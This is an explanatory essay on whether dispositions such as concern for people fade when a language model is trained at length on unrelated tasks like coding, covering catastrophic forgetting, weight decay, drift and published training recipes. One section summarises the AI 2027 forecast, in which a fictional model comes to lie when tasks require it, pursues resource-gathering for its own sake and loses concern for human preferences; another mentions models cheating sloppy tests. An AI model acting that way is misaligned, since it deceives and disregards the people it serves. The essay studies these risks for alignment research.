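# How unused dispositions could fade during long training of AI models

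## The question and the terms it needs

Large language models are neural networks that first learn to predict human-written text and are then trained further to become assistants and agents. From the text they learn grammar and facts, but also dispositions, which are stable tendencies to respond in a certain way to a certain kind of situation. For example, a model may react with concern when someone in a conversation seems to be in distress. Developers who want a model to keep such a tendency need to know how later training affects it, including training unrelated to it.

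Suppose a model has learned concern for people from human text, and its developer then trains it for many thousands of steps on programming problems. The model writes a program, automatic tests run it, and the model receives a reward of one if every test passes and zero if any fails. Concern for people does not affect the reward. What, if anything, would weaken that concern during this training?

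Parts of real training look much like this. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a coding stage in which Nvidia researchers used about 3,500 hard problems from competitive programming sites. At each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 128 problems. A server ran the resulting 2,048 programs against test cases, and the reward was strictly pass or fail.

There is also some evidence that text instils dispositions in the first place. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI systems. Models trained on more favourable portrayals of AI scored better on tests of alignment (roughly, how far a model acts as its developers intend), and the gain survived the later training that made them assistants. It is less clear whether the gain would survive much longer training of that kind.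 Anthropic also raises this doubt about its *persona selection model*, which treats an AI assistant as a character that the network learned from text and that later training refines. The company's open concern is that longer and more intensive training of this kind may make AI systems less persona-like.

### How developers train a language model

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. It adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the network gets better at predicting the next token in a text. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and pretraining uses trillions of them.

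Mid-training is a stage of text training between pretraining and post-training. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out, but the data usually mix general text with more code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text. The updates to the weights also get smaller. *ReMiT* (2026) describes how the learning rate, which scales each update, falls from its pretraining plateau almost to zero.

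Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions with written answers, and the model learns to give the tokens of those answers a higher probability. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own answers and training raises their expected reward, as described in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026). Outcome-based reinforcement learning bases the reward only on the result, such as whether the answer is correct or the program passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) states that Mellum 2's developers preferred such checks to a learned reward model because all their prompts allowed an unambiguous test and the noise of a learned judge could have dominated the training signal.

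The kind of post-training matters a good deal for a disposition like concern. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of the example answers, and therefore their tone, so many curt examples teach curtness. An outcome reward doesn't depend on tone, so it leaves many more dispositions *unexercised*, meaning that they neither raise nor lower the reward in the current training.

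*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full recipe for an open model family, which shows how the stages of training compare in size. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model was trained on about 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in mid-training, 50 billion in a stage for long documents and 45 billion in supervised fine-tuning. It was then trained on pairs of better and worse answers, followed by 1,400 steps of reinforcement learning. The longest reinforcement learning run in the paper's list of settings took 2,000 steps, fewer than the "many thousands" in the opening case. The steps were also small, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶, 300 times lower than the pretraining peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴. About a fifth of the reinforcement learning prompts were general chat, where another language model graded the answers for quality, so a considerate answer could still earn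 reward even though no test checked for it.

### One training step in three parts

An optimizer is the rule that turns a batch of graded attempts into a change in the weights. The Nemotron run used a common one, AdamW. AdamW smooths the gradient over recent steps and rescales it by a running estimate of its usual size. Without those refinements, one step for a single weight w looks like this:

new w = (1 − ηλ) · old w − η · (g + ξ)

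Here η is the learning rate, λ the weight decay coefficient, g the gradient signal and ξ the noise.

The gradient signal is the average push on the weight over all the problems and attempts that the training could produce. No developer can compute that average, so the optimizer estimates it from a batch. The noise is the difference between this estimate and the true average. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) splits the gradient this way to analyze AdamW.

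Suppose that in some attempts the model adds a considerate remark for whoever will read the code, and that the remark doesn't affect the test results. Over all possible attempts, those with a remark pass as often as those without, so on average the reward makes the habit neither more nor less likely. In a single batch, however, the attempts with remarks may happen to do better, and the update then makes remarks slightly more likely. The next batch may have the opposite effect. These random changes continue even when the model has little left to learn. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) notes that, in small networks that have already memorised their training data, the variance of the gradients keeps AdamW's update terms away from zero even when the gradients are small.

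Weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) explains that AdamW applies this factor directly to the weights, outside the gradient calculation. The shrinkage therefore continues whatever the data contain. The gradient counteracts it for weights that the current training depends on, such as those that help with coding, but the other weights keep shrinking. *Statistical Inference for Rank Allocation in Low-Rank Adaptation* points out that, as a result, AdamW need not settle at a point where the average gradient is zero. The trained network thus depends on the optimizer as well as the reward.

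### Features, readouts and two kinds of disuse

Saying that a disposition "fades" is vague unless we specify what would change inside the network. A *feature* is a concept or pattern that a network encodes, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the network's activations, the numbers a layer produces for a given input. A *readout* is the later computation that picks up a feature and turns it into behaviour. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of "yellow". One layer encodes that something is yellow, and later layers must extract this from that layer's activations before it can affect the output. Concern for a person in distress would need at least a feature for distress and a readout that leads from it to a caring response.

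A network can encode more features than it has dimensions if some of their directions overlap. This is called *superposition*. A feature's *allocated capacity* is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how cleanly the network can separate that feature from the others.

The features behind an unexercised disposition can be in one of two conditions, which the theory treats very differently. An *inactive feature* does not switch on for any input in the current training. For example, a model that works through problems about sorting and shortest paths may never see an input that activates its feature for grief. An *active but unrewarded feature* does switch on, but the reward does not depend on it. For example, programming puzzles are often framed as short stories in which Alice and Bob divide sweets or a teacher seats a class. Features for people and fairness may well switch on while the model reads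 these stories, but they do not affect whether its solution passes the tests.

In the simplified network that Masip and colleagues analyse, an inactive feature receives no gradient, so it changes only if weight decay shrinks it. An active feature that is uninformative for the new task keeps receiving updates, and nothing in the training favours keeping it intact. If this carries over to language models, a model's concern for people would be more likely to erode in training that keeps bringing people up without rewarding concern than in training where people never appear.

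### What a drop in behaviour can mean

If the model shows less concern after the coding run, there are three possible explanations. The feature may be gone, so the network no longer registers distress. The readout may be gone, so the network still registers distress but this does not affect its output. Or both may be intact, but the evaluators' prompts do not elicit the tendency. The prospects for repair also differ. Masip and colleagues argue that later layers cannot recover capacity that a feature has lost, but that realigning the readout can restore performance as long as the features have kept their full capacity.

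A score on a behavioural test cannot distinguish these cases. Research on *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new, goes back to McCloskey and Cohen in 1989 and has mostly relied on such scores. Yet *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) recounts how a different prompt or brief training on a few old examples can bring back an ability that seemed lost.

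*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment in which a model learned one task and then a second. Its performance on the first task collapsed within about 150 steps of training on the second. The researchers took checkpoints along the way, retrained each for one pass on half of the first task's data, and tested it on the other half. Recovery stayed near 100% through those 150 steps and was still 96% at the end of the second task, so the model had retained most of its knowledge of the first task.

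This test works for facts because a model can't infer the facts in one half of the data from those in the other. Dispositions are harder to test this way because a disposition such as concern generalises. A few examples might reteach it to a model that had lost it entirely, so a quick recovery would be little evidence that the model had kept it. A fairer test would also measure how fast a comparable model that never had the disposition learns it.

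### Passive decay, active overwriting and the possible routes

*Passive decay* is the loss of a disposition without any training signal against it. *Active overwriting* is the loss of a disposition because training rewards behaviour that conflicts with it. For example, if sloppy tests let a program pass by cheating, a model that refuses to cheat earns less reward, so training pushes against its honesty. The coding case is harder to explain because it contains no such conflict.

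A model trained on coding could still lose its concern for people in four ways. The first is catastrophic forgetting, in which the updates that improve coding also change weights that this concern depends on. The second is weight decay, which could shrink the weights that coding does not need a little at every step. The third is random drift, in which noise in the updates could add up wherever the reward does not constrain the weights. The fourth is competition for representational room, in which features useful for coding could displace older ones if the space is too small for all of them. However, the circuits behind concern for people may also be the ones used to work out what a user wants, in which case training on tasks would maintain them.

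### The account in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a narrative forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes in detail how such a loss might happen, and labels the account "best-guess speculation". In the story, a fictional company successfully trains a model, Agent-3, to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. It then gives the model agency training, which teaches it to complete tasks on its own. The model acquires subgoals that help with almost any task, such as gathering information, accumulating resources and impressing people. At first it pursues them in order to be a better assistant, and some of its circuitry explicitly reasons from the subgoal back to that motive. But this reasoning "consumes compute and/or occasionally gets in the way", so training gradually reduces it until it hardly ever happens, and the model comes to pursue the subgoals for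 their own sake. Its successor, Agent-4, has almost no concern left for human preferences, which *AI 2027* compares to how much most people care about the preferences of insects.

The most natural interpretation of the step from motive to subgoal is that Agent-3 loses a readout. It may still have the concept of helping people, but the concept no longer affects what the model does.

Much of the account describes active overwriting. Where the old motive "gets in the way", it lowers reward, and training removes it. Two other changes in the account are also active overwriting. The meaning of "honest" shifts until a convenient turn of phrase no longer counts as a lie, and the model comes to accept lying when a task requires it.

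The "consumes compute" part comes closest to passive decay, since the reward doesn't penalize the motive itself. Whether the decay is passive depends on whether computation is scarce. In the Olmo 3 runs for reasoning models, a response could be at most 32,768 tokens long. A model that spends some of those tokens recalling why it helps people has fewer left for the problem, and will occasionally run out. Training would then weakly discourage that reasoning, and its loss would be a mild case of active overwriting. If the reasoning instead runs in parts of the network that would otherwise sit idle, it takes nothing away from work on the problem, and would have to fade by one of the passive routes.

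## When training on other tasks changes an unused feature, in theory

Catastrophic forgetting has the longest research history of the four routes by which an unused disposition could fade. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes the experiment that McCloskey and Cohen used to draw attention to it in 1989. They trained a small network on 17 sums involving the number one, such as 4 + 1, until it got all of them right, and then on 17 sums involving the number two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% within ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People in a comparable experiment with word pairs forgot the old pairs only gradually.

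McCloskey and Cohen, and Ratcliff a year later, attributed the problem to storing everything the network knows in one set of weights. French argued that the damage depends on how much the internal representations of old and new material overlap, and most early remedies tried to reduce that overlap. French's review also reports a finding by McRae and Hetherington that is more encouraging for today's pretrained models. In domains with a lot of regular structure, the interference disappeared if the network had first trained on a random sample from the domain.

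The new sums shared digits with the old ones but mostly had different answers, so training pushed directly against some of what the network had learned instead of just leaving it unused. The coding example is different because nothing in the new task contradicts concern for people. To see what happens in that case, we need to follow a single feature that the new task doesn't need.

### What gradient descent does to one feature

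The simplified network of Masip and colleagues, which they call the *feature-reader model*, has one layer that encodes features and a readout that turns them into an output:

output = w · Φf(x)

Here f(x) lists how strongly each feature is active for an input x. Φ is a table whose column i, the feature vector φ_i, gives the direction and strength with which the layer encodes feature i. If the layer has m dimensions, each feature vector has m numbers, and so does the readout w. The output is the dot product of w and the layer's activation. Training on a new task adjusts both Φ and w to reduce the squared error between the output and the correct label y.

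For a single example, gradient descent changes φ_i by −η · (output − y) · f_i(x) · w, which is the learning rate times the error, the feature's activation and the readout. Averaging over all the new task's examples gives the theorem at the centre of the model:

average change in φ_i = −η (Σ_j γ_j Σ_ij − β_i) w

The Σ_j in front is an ordinary sum over all features j. The other symbols have the following meanings:

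- γ_j is the dot product of w and φ_j, and measures how strongly the readout relies on feature j.
- Σ_ij is the co-activation of features i and j, the average of f_i times f_j.
- β_i is the contribution of feature i, the average of y times f_i. It measures how well the feature predicts the label.

The bracket is the average product of the error and feature i's activation. So a feature's vector moves if the output tends to be too high, or too low, when that feature is active.

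In a run of sorting problems, for example, a feature for grief is inactive on every input, so its co-activation with every other feature is zero, and so is its contribution. With η = 0.1 and ignoring weight decay, the change at every step is −0.1 · (0 − 0) · w = 0.

A feature for people is active in the story problems, although the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose its co-activation with feature j is 0.5 and the readout uses j with strength γ_j = 1. The readout does not use the people feature (γ_i = 0), and the people feature does not predict the label (β_i = 0). The first step then changes the people feature's vector by −0.1 · (1 · 0.5 − 0) · w = −0.05w. The feature moves because it is active when the output is too high, and moving it away from the readout lowers the output.

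Later steps are smaller because γ_i is now slightly negative and cancels part of the error. If w has length 1, the average squared activation of the people feature is 1, and nothing else changes, then the second step is −0.045w and the total movement levels off at −0.5w. In real training, w and φ_j also change, which further reduces the error. Movement therefore doesn't grow in proportion to the amount of training. The average push ends once the remaining errors no longer correlate with the feature, but a long run that keeps introducing new kinds of problem would keep producing errors that do.

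Whether this movement weakens concern depends on the old readout, which leads from the people feature to a caring response. If the readout is orthogonal to w, its output doesn't change. If its dot product with w is 0.2, a shift of −0.5w lowers its output by 0.1, and if the dot product is −0.2, the output rises by 0.1. So the equation predicts that an active but unrewarded feature will be disturbed, but the disposition won't necessarily weaken. Over many such disturbances it is still more likely to weaken, because nothing in the new task corrects damaging changes. *Towards Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li, Wang and Liu, 2025) analyses a different kind of network. According to Masip and colleagues' summary, forgetting occurs there when an old feature reappears with a strong signal but no correlation with the new labels.

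Direct conflict would make the first step larger. If the people feature predicted the opposite of the readout's current output, say with β_i = −0.5, the bracket would be 1 instead of 0.5, doubling the step. Masip and colleagues call this the worst case, but in their simulations uninformative features led to slightly more forgetting than conflicting ones.

### Several readouts, and readouts that change

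With a single readout, every update to a feature vector points along w, so training doesn't change what the vector encodes in the other m − 1 dimensions (19 in a layer with 20 dimensions).

With p readouts, the update is a sum of pushes along p different vectors. In the worst case, where no vector is a combination of the others, only m − p dimensions remain safe. Five readouts in the 20-dimensional layer leave 15, and 20 readouts leave none. The final layer of a language model has one readout for every token in its vocabulary, usually far more readouts than dimensions, so in the worst case no dimension there is safe. However, some readouts push much harder than others. When a model trains on predicting text, the readout of a wrong token pushes in proportion to the probability that the model gives that token. In the middle of a sorting function, most words have a probability close to zero,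 so their readouts barely push.

Wider layers should help preserve an unused feature, because they add dimensions without adding readouts. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2021) reports experiments in which increasing width alone significantly reduced forgetting, but *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning* (2024) reports little further gain beyond a width of about 2,000.

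The feature-reader model also gives each task its own readout and doesn't change the old ones. But a language model uses many of the same later layers for everything, so training on code can change how the model reads a feature even if the feature itself doesn't change. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this for a two-layer linear network. Gradient descent leaves the encoding of any input direction that is absent from the training data unchanged. But the readout adapts to the features that did change, which makes its outputs worse for the absent directions. On ten image datasets, training the whole network gave 2% higher accuracy on familiar kinds of images than training only the readout, but 7% lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones.

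Those networks started with a random readout, which forced large changes early on. When Kumar and colleagues fitted the readout first, the features moved 10 to 100 times less. Further training of a finished language model resembles this second case, since the model's readouts already work. Even so, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that harmless fine-tuning disrupted the mapping from language models' internal safety representations to refusals, while leaving the representations in place.

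### Why depth weakens the protection of inactive features

In the feature-reader model, each feature vector consists of numbers that no other feature uses, but in a deeper network it is the product of several layers of weights that also process other features.

Training on other tasks can change an unused feature even in a model with two layers. Suppose the first layer encodes grief as a vector h_i, and a weight matrix in the second layer turns h_i into the feature vector φ_i. Grief is inactive, so h_i gets no gradient. But the active features change the matrix, so it will process h_i differently the next time grief comes up. Under gradient descent, each active feature j changes φ_i by −η · e_j · (h_i · h_j) · w, where e_j is the value of the bracket for feature j. With η = 0.1, e_j = 0.5 and an overlap h_i · h_j of 0.2, φ_i changes by −0.01w, although no training example involved grief.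 φ_i is fully protected only if h_i is orthogonal to the encodings of all the active features, and in a layer with superposition many encodings overlap.

Masip and colleagues conjecture that such changes compound from layer to layer. They also expect features to fade more easily than they rotate, because a feature keeps its direction only if all the layers stay coordinated, while any single layer can weaken it. In their simulations, deeper networks forgot somewhat even when the tasks shared no features.

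The evidence from trained networks on how depth affects forgetting is less consistent than the evidence on width. *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning* (2022) reports more forgetting in simple networks with eight layers than in those with two. In *On the Diminishing Returns of Width for Continual Learning*, forgetting rose with depth up to three layers and then fell on most datasets, partly because the deepest networks had learned the tasks less well and so had less to forget.

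Findings are more consistent about where in a network the changes occur. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained image classifiers on two tasks in turn, then reset some layers to their state after the first task. Resetting the layers nearest the output restored much of the accuracy lost on the first task, while resetting those nearest the input restored much less. Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, derive an upper bound on how far a layer's representation of an old task can shift. The bound rises faster and further in later layers, and more slowly in wider networks. If language models behave similarly, abstract features that form late in the network, perhaps including those that represent another person's distress, are more likely to change than features for spelling or syntax.

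### Why intermediate similarity does the most damage

In many experiments, a model retains an old task well when the new task is very different or nearly identical, and poorly when the similarity is in between. Researchers call this relation U-shaped. Because training barely changes inactive features but can change active ones, one might instead expect forgetting to increase steadily with the similarity between the tasks.

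Ramasesh and colleagues explain this with a model in which the features stay fixed and only the final readout learns. Training on a new example changes the output for an old one in proportion to the overlap between their features, so nothing is forgotten when there is no overlap. Overlap is greatest when the tasks are identical, but then the new training only repeats the old. Forgetting therefore requires tasks that overlap enough for new training to change the old outputs, and differ enough for those changes to make the outputs worse. Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, found the same pattern in a small network whose features could also change. They suggest that the network can assign separate neurons to two unrelated tasks but has trouble separating partly correlated ones.

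The effect of training on another task depends on how similarly the network represents the two tasks, which depends on what it learned before. Ramasesh and colleagues found that a classifier trained only to tell two kinds of object apart forgot more when it then learned about animals than when it learned about other objects. By contrast, when a classifier had started with both animals and objects, training on two new objects mainly damaged its knowledge of the old objects. It had already learned to represent animals and objects differently, so the two interfered less. A large language model has learned to distinguish many contexts, so by this reasoning its representations of a grieving user and of a sorting problem should overlap little.

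*Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning* (Hiratani, 2024) gives an exact formula for a linear network's error on an old task after training on a new one. The error is a²(a² − 2ab + 1), where a is the similarity of the two tasks' input features and b is the similarity of the outputs the tasks require for those features, each from 0 to 1. An error of 0 means perfect retention, and 1 is the error of an untrained network.

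| Feature similarity a | Same outputs (b = 1) | Partly similar outputs (b = 0.5) | Unrelated outputs (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Only the column for identical outputs has its peak in the middle. The peak also appears if feature similarity and output similarity rise together, with a maximum error of 0.25 at a similarity of about 0.7. If the new task attaches unrelated outputs to familiar features, forgetting gets worse as the features become more similar. This last case applies to story problems about people, which contain familiar features but require a program as output. The risk depends on how similarly the network represents a story about Alice dividing sweets and a message from someone in distress.

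### From the simple model to a transformer

Language models are transformers, deep networks in which every weight matrix serves a very large number of features, so the assumption that training adjusts each feature vector directly fails badly. The result from Kumar and colleagues suggests that a weight matrix instead changes only along the directions of the activations that reach it during training. A long run on varied problems may involve nearly every direction to some extent, so inactive features may change slightly rather than not at all. Features that overlap little with the activations common in coding should still change very little.

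A small effect at the start may also grow. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider training whose gradient initially has almost no component along the weight directions that a model's safety behaviour depends on. As the weights change, the gradient can turn towards those directions. Movement along them then grows with the square of training time and the harm with the fourth power, so doubling the training time multiplies the harm by 16. This holds only early in training, and the proof assumes that the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions at a certain minimum rate. Springer and colleagues did not measure that rate in language models because doing so would take too much computation. Their result shows that training can damage safety behaviour even if the gradient initially has no component along these directions, but not how often this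 happens in practice.

Because it assumes linear features, the equation can understate or overstate how easily a feature is disturbed. Some concepts, such as the days of the week, seem to need more than one direction. A transformer can also change which inputs activate a feature, whereas the feature-reader model takes the activations as given. Both make a feature easier to disturb than the equation implies. However, some nonlinear units output exactly zero when they are off. If such a unit stays off throughout training, its incoming and outgoing weights receive no gradient.

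Reinforcement learning has a similar effect to squared error. Suppose a model must choose one token and receives a reward of 1 for the right one. On average, training changes each token's score in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. If the right token has a probability of 0.6 and a single wrong one has 0.4, their scores get pushes of +0.24 and −0.24. Training moves every active feature, relevant or not, towards the readout of the right token and away from that of the wrong one, but it doesn't move inactive features. Once the right token has a probability of 0.99, the pushes shrink to about 0.01.

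If considerate remarks don't affect the test results, the same calculation gives an average push of zero on the habit of making them. Any systematic change to that habit must therefore come through features and weights it shares with programming.

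## How fast weight decay shrinks what is not used

Weight decay could gradually erase a feature even when it is inactive and gets no gradient. Whether this happens within a real training run depends on the learning rate, the decay coefficient and the number of steps, which developers often publish.

### The half-life of an unused weight

With AdamW, one step changes a weight w as follows:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − ηu

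As before, η is the learning rate and λ the decay coefficient, while u is AdamW's smoothed and rescaled gradient. Because of the rescaling, u has a typical size of about 1 whether the raw gradients are large or small. A weight that receives no gradient has u = 0, so each step simply multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. After many steps, the fraction that remains is almost exactly

exp(−λ Σ η)

where Σ η is the sum of the learning rates over all the steps. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) introduces the name *cumulative weight decay* for this fraction. At a constant learning rate, the weight falls to 37% of its starting value after 1/(ηλ) steps, and to half after 0.69/(ηλ) steps.

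In pretraining, λ = 0.1 has become the usual default, according to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026). With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴, the half-life of an unused weight is then about 23,000 steps. Pretraining runs often last hundreds of thousands of steps, or many half-lives. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* estimates that the updates from the first 40% of OLMo 7B's pretraining had decayed to almost nothing by the end of the run. Decay removes what later text no longer supports, but OLMo 7B kept its grammar because later text kept reinforcing it.

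Reinforcement learning typically uses a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶. With the same λ, the half-life is 6.9 million steps, and a run of 10,000 steps removes 0.1% of an unused weight.

### The same sum for published recipes

Most recipes for reinforcement learning imply even less shrinkage, because they use a smaller λ. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the settings for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model at every stage after pretraining. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), the longest run on an 8-billion-parameter model took roughly 7,500 steps. *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes the training of a trillion-parameter model.

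Some entries in the table below rest on assumptions. Ettinger and colleagues list no decay coefficient for the reinforcement learning of Olmo 3, so the table uses 0.1, the highest value in any of these reinforcement learning recipes. That value comes from one configuration in *ProAS* (2026), which otherwise uses 0.01. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for more than 8,000 steps, according to *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025). Its learning rate in the table is the one *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives for a related model with 32 billion parameters.

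| Training run | Learning rate | λ | Steps | Loss of an unused weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, mid-training | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 0 | 0.1 | 23,852 | 8.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B, supervised fine-tuning | 3 × 10⁻⁵, falling to 0 | 0 | 13,466 | none |
| OLMo 2 1B, each reinforcement learning stage | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | 2,604 | 0.001% |
| 8B model, longest run | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.01 | about 7,500 | 0.004% |
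| Trillion-parameter model, reasoning stage | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 10,000 (assumed) | 0.02% |
| Olmo 3 7B, reasoning model | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 (assumed) | 1,400 | 0.014% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 2 × 10⁻⁶ (assumed) | 0.1 (assumed) | 8,000 | 0.16% |

Some developers turn weight decay off. *CoLT* (2026), which trains models to reason partly in internal activations instead of words, sets λ to zero for both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Unused weights then don't shrink, however long the training run.

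One training step can include several updates, and decay acts at each update. Olmo 3's run for its non-reasoning model split each step's data into four minibatches, so decay acted four times per step. Even multiplying by sixteen would leave most of the reinforcement learning figures below 0.5%. Rounding could also make the figures too high, because in 32-bit arithmetic a decay factor of 1 − 10⁻⁸ rounds to exactly 1. With η = 10⁻⁶ and λ = 0.01, the decay may therefore not happen at all.

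Mid-training shrinks an unused weight thousands of times more than a reinforcement learning stage does, so if decay weakens a disposition after pretraining, it most likely does so during mid-training. However, mid-training data usually still include general text in which people grieve, quarrel and comfort each other, so the features behind concern for people would rarely go unused.

### Why a weight in use stops shrinking

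A weight that keeps receiving updates doesn't shrink to zero, even if the updates are pure noise. Suppose u has an average of zero, a typical size of 1 and no relation to the current value of w. The average of w² then changes at each step as follows:

new average of w² = (1 − ηλ)² · old average of w² + η²

Each step, decay removes about 2ηλw² from w² and the noise adds η². The two cancel when w² = η/(2λ), so the weight settles at a typical size of √(η/(2λ)). At the pretraining rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.1, that size is 0.039.

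Nakatsuka and Kubo (2026), in *Selective Weight Decay Opens Two Mismatches*, simulated weights that receive a gradient only occasionally. A weight that received one in 10% of steps settled at 86% of the balance, and one that received it in 1% of steps settled at 50%. Use in as few as 1% of steps is therefore enough to keep a weight from vanishing.

But a weight can keep its size and still lose what it encodes. The update rule multiplies the old value by the same factor whether or not new noise arrives. After several half-lives, a weight whose decay is balanced by noise may be as large as before but consist almost entirely of recent noise. It preserves its old value only if the gradient keeps pushing it back towards that value.

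A very weak push is enough to cancel decay. The average of u has to equal −λw, which for a weight of 0.04 and λ = 0.1 is −0.004, or 0.4% of the typical size of u. So if concern for people uses some of the same weights as programming, even slight use in programming could keep those weights from shrinking. But it would keep them at values that suit programming, which may not be the values that concern for people depends on.

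Nakatsuka and Kubo also measured how the size of a weight depends on use. They trained small networks with the OLMo 2 design and, in some of them, applied decay to the embedding table, which stores one row of numbers for each token. After 22,000 updates, the rows for frequent tokens were at 96% to 99% of the predicted balance, those for tokens of intermediate frequency at 69%, and those for rare tokens at 36%. Rows for tokens that never occurred in the training text shrank to zero. This roughly matches the exponential formula, which predicts that a row without any gradient should keep only about 2% of its initial size at the high learning rate of these small networks.

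The tokens that never occurred are a clear example of passive decay, since nothing in the data counteracted the shrinking of their rows. An inactive feature in a language model would decay the same way if it had weights of its own, but the decay would take millions of steps at the learning rates used in reinforcement learning.

### What happened to OLMo 2's decayed and exempt weights

Developers can exempt some groups of weights from decay. OLMo 2's developers exempted the input embedding table because training was less stable when it decayed. They applied decay to the other weights, including the *gains*, learned multipliers that set how strongly each attention or feed-forward block contributes to the network's running total of activations.

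Nakatsuka and Kubo followed both groups through public checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model. For the first 300,000 steps after warm-up, the learning rate stayed close to 4 × 10⁻⁴, at which decay alone would halve a weight about every 17,000 steps. The average size of the gains in the first attention block fell from 0.58 at step 10,000 to 0.15 at step 40,000, close to the 0.17 expected from decay alone. By step 150,000 they had levelled off at 0.055, near the balance of 0.044, whereas decay alone would have left about 0.002. The exempt table kept growing as noisy updates accumulated, from 0.068 at step 40,000 to 0.153 at step 300,000.

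This divergence changed the input to the network's second layer. At step 40,000, the raw embedding of the current token made up 18% of that input's power, and the first layer's output supplied most of the rest. At step 100,000, the raw embedding made up 92%.

To check that the decay settings caused the change, Nakatsuka and Kubo trained small networks with weight decay on the embedding table, the gains, both or neither, using three random seeds for each combination. With OLMo 2's combination, in which only the gains decayed, the embedding's share reached 77%. It levelled off at 32% when both decayed, and stayed at 5% or below when the gains didn't decay, whether or not the table did. They had wrongly predicted that the share would pass 50% even with a decayed table.

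So an optimizer setting can change the relative strength of two signals without any reason in the data. Here the network adapted because pretraining continued and later layers learned to use the new mixture. Training on a narrow set of tasks would not correct such a change in features that the tasks don't use. The relative strengths would still have to shift noticeably first, which in OLMo 2 took tens of thousands of steps at a learning rate 400 times that of typical reinforcement learning.

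### What the estimate leaves out

The formula describes a single weight, but a disposition depends on many weights in several layers. If a signal passes through ten weight matrices and each has shrunk by 0.1%, the signal shrinks by about 1%. At pretraining rates, such a signal would halve in about 2,300 steps, compared with 23,000 for a single weight. This is one reason Masip and colleagues consider depth a risk for inactive features. Transformers limit the effect because each layer adds its output to a running total, so a feature can pass many layers without going through their weights.

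Normalization cancels part of the shrinkage. Transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard overall size, so if everything that feeds into this step shrinks by 0.1%, the output stays the same. But rescaling preserves ratios, so if the features used in programming keep their strength while the feature for grief shrinks, the grief feature will still be weaker relative to the others after rescaling.

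Whether a weaker feature is harder to read depends on how much it overlaps with other features. If two equally strong features have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3, each has an allocated capacity of 0.92 by the measure Masip and colleagues use. If one of them shrinks to half its strength, its capacity falls to 0.74, and at a quarter it falls to 0.41. A shrinkage of 0.1% changes its capacity too little to matter. A feature that overlaps with no others keeps a capacity of 1 until it vanishes, though a readout that doesn't adjust will still receive a weaker signal.

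Even with these corrections, decay would do little to weaken unused dispositions over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. But a model can forget faster than its weights decay. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* tested this on a model with 124 million parameters that had seen certain benchmark questions up to 144 times. The model was then trained on other text with four different values of λ. A larger λ made it forget faster, but with every value its advantage on those questions disappeared faster than the cumulative decay. It also forgot when trained without decay. So even though decay does little during reinforcement learning, unused dispositions could still fade faster in other ways.

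### Decay as a deliberate way to forget

Two papers from 2026 treat the fading of old weights as useful. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) proposes FADE, a method that gives each weight its own decay rate and adjusts it during training. FADE raises a weight's decay rate when more decay would have reduced the latest prediction error, and lowers it when less would have. The decay rate λ isn't multiplied by the learning rate, so a weight mainly reflects updates from roughly the last 1/λ steps.

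In the simplest test of FADE, a linear model received 20 random inputs at every step. Five of them determined the correct answer, and every 20 steps the effect of one of these five changed sign. The other 15 had no effect. FADE learned a decay rate of about 0.02 for the weights of the relevant inputs, which gives them a memory of about 50 steps. For the weights of the irrelevant inputs, it learned a rate of about 0.9, which erases 90% of a weight each step. FADE's average error was 1.65, compared with 2.73 for the best fixed decay rate.

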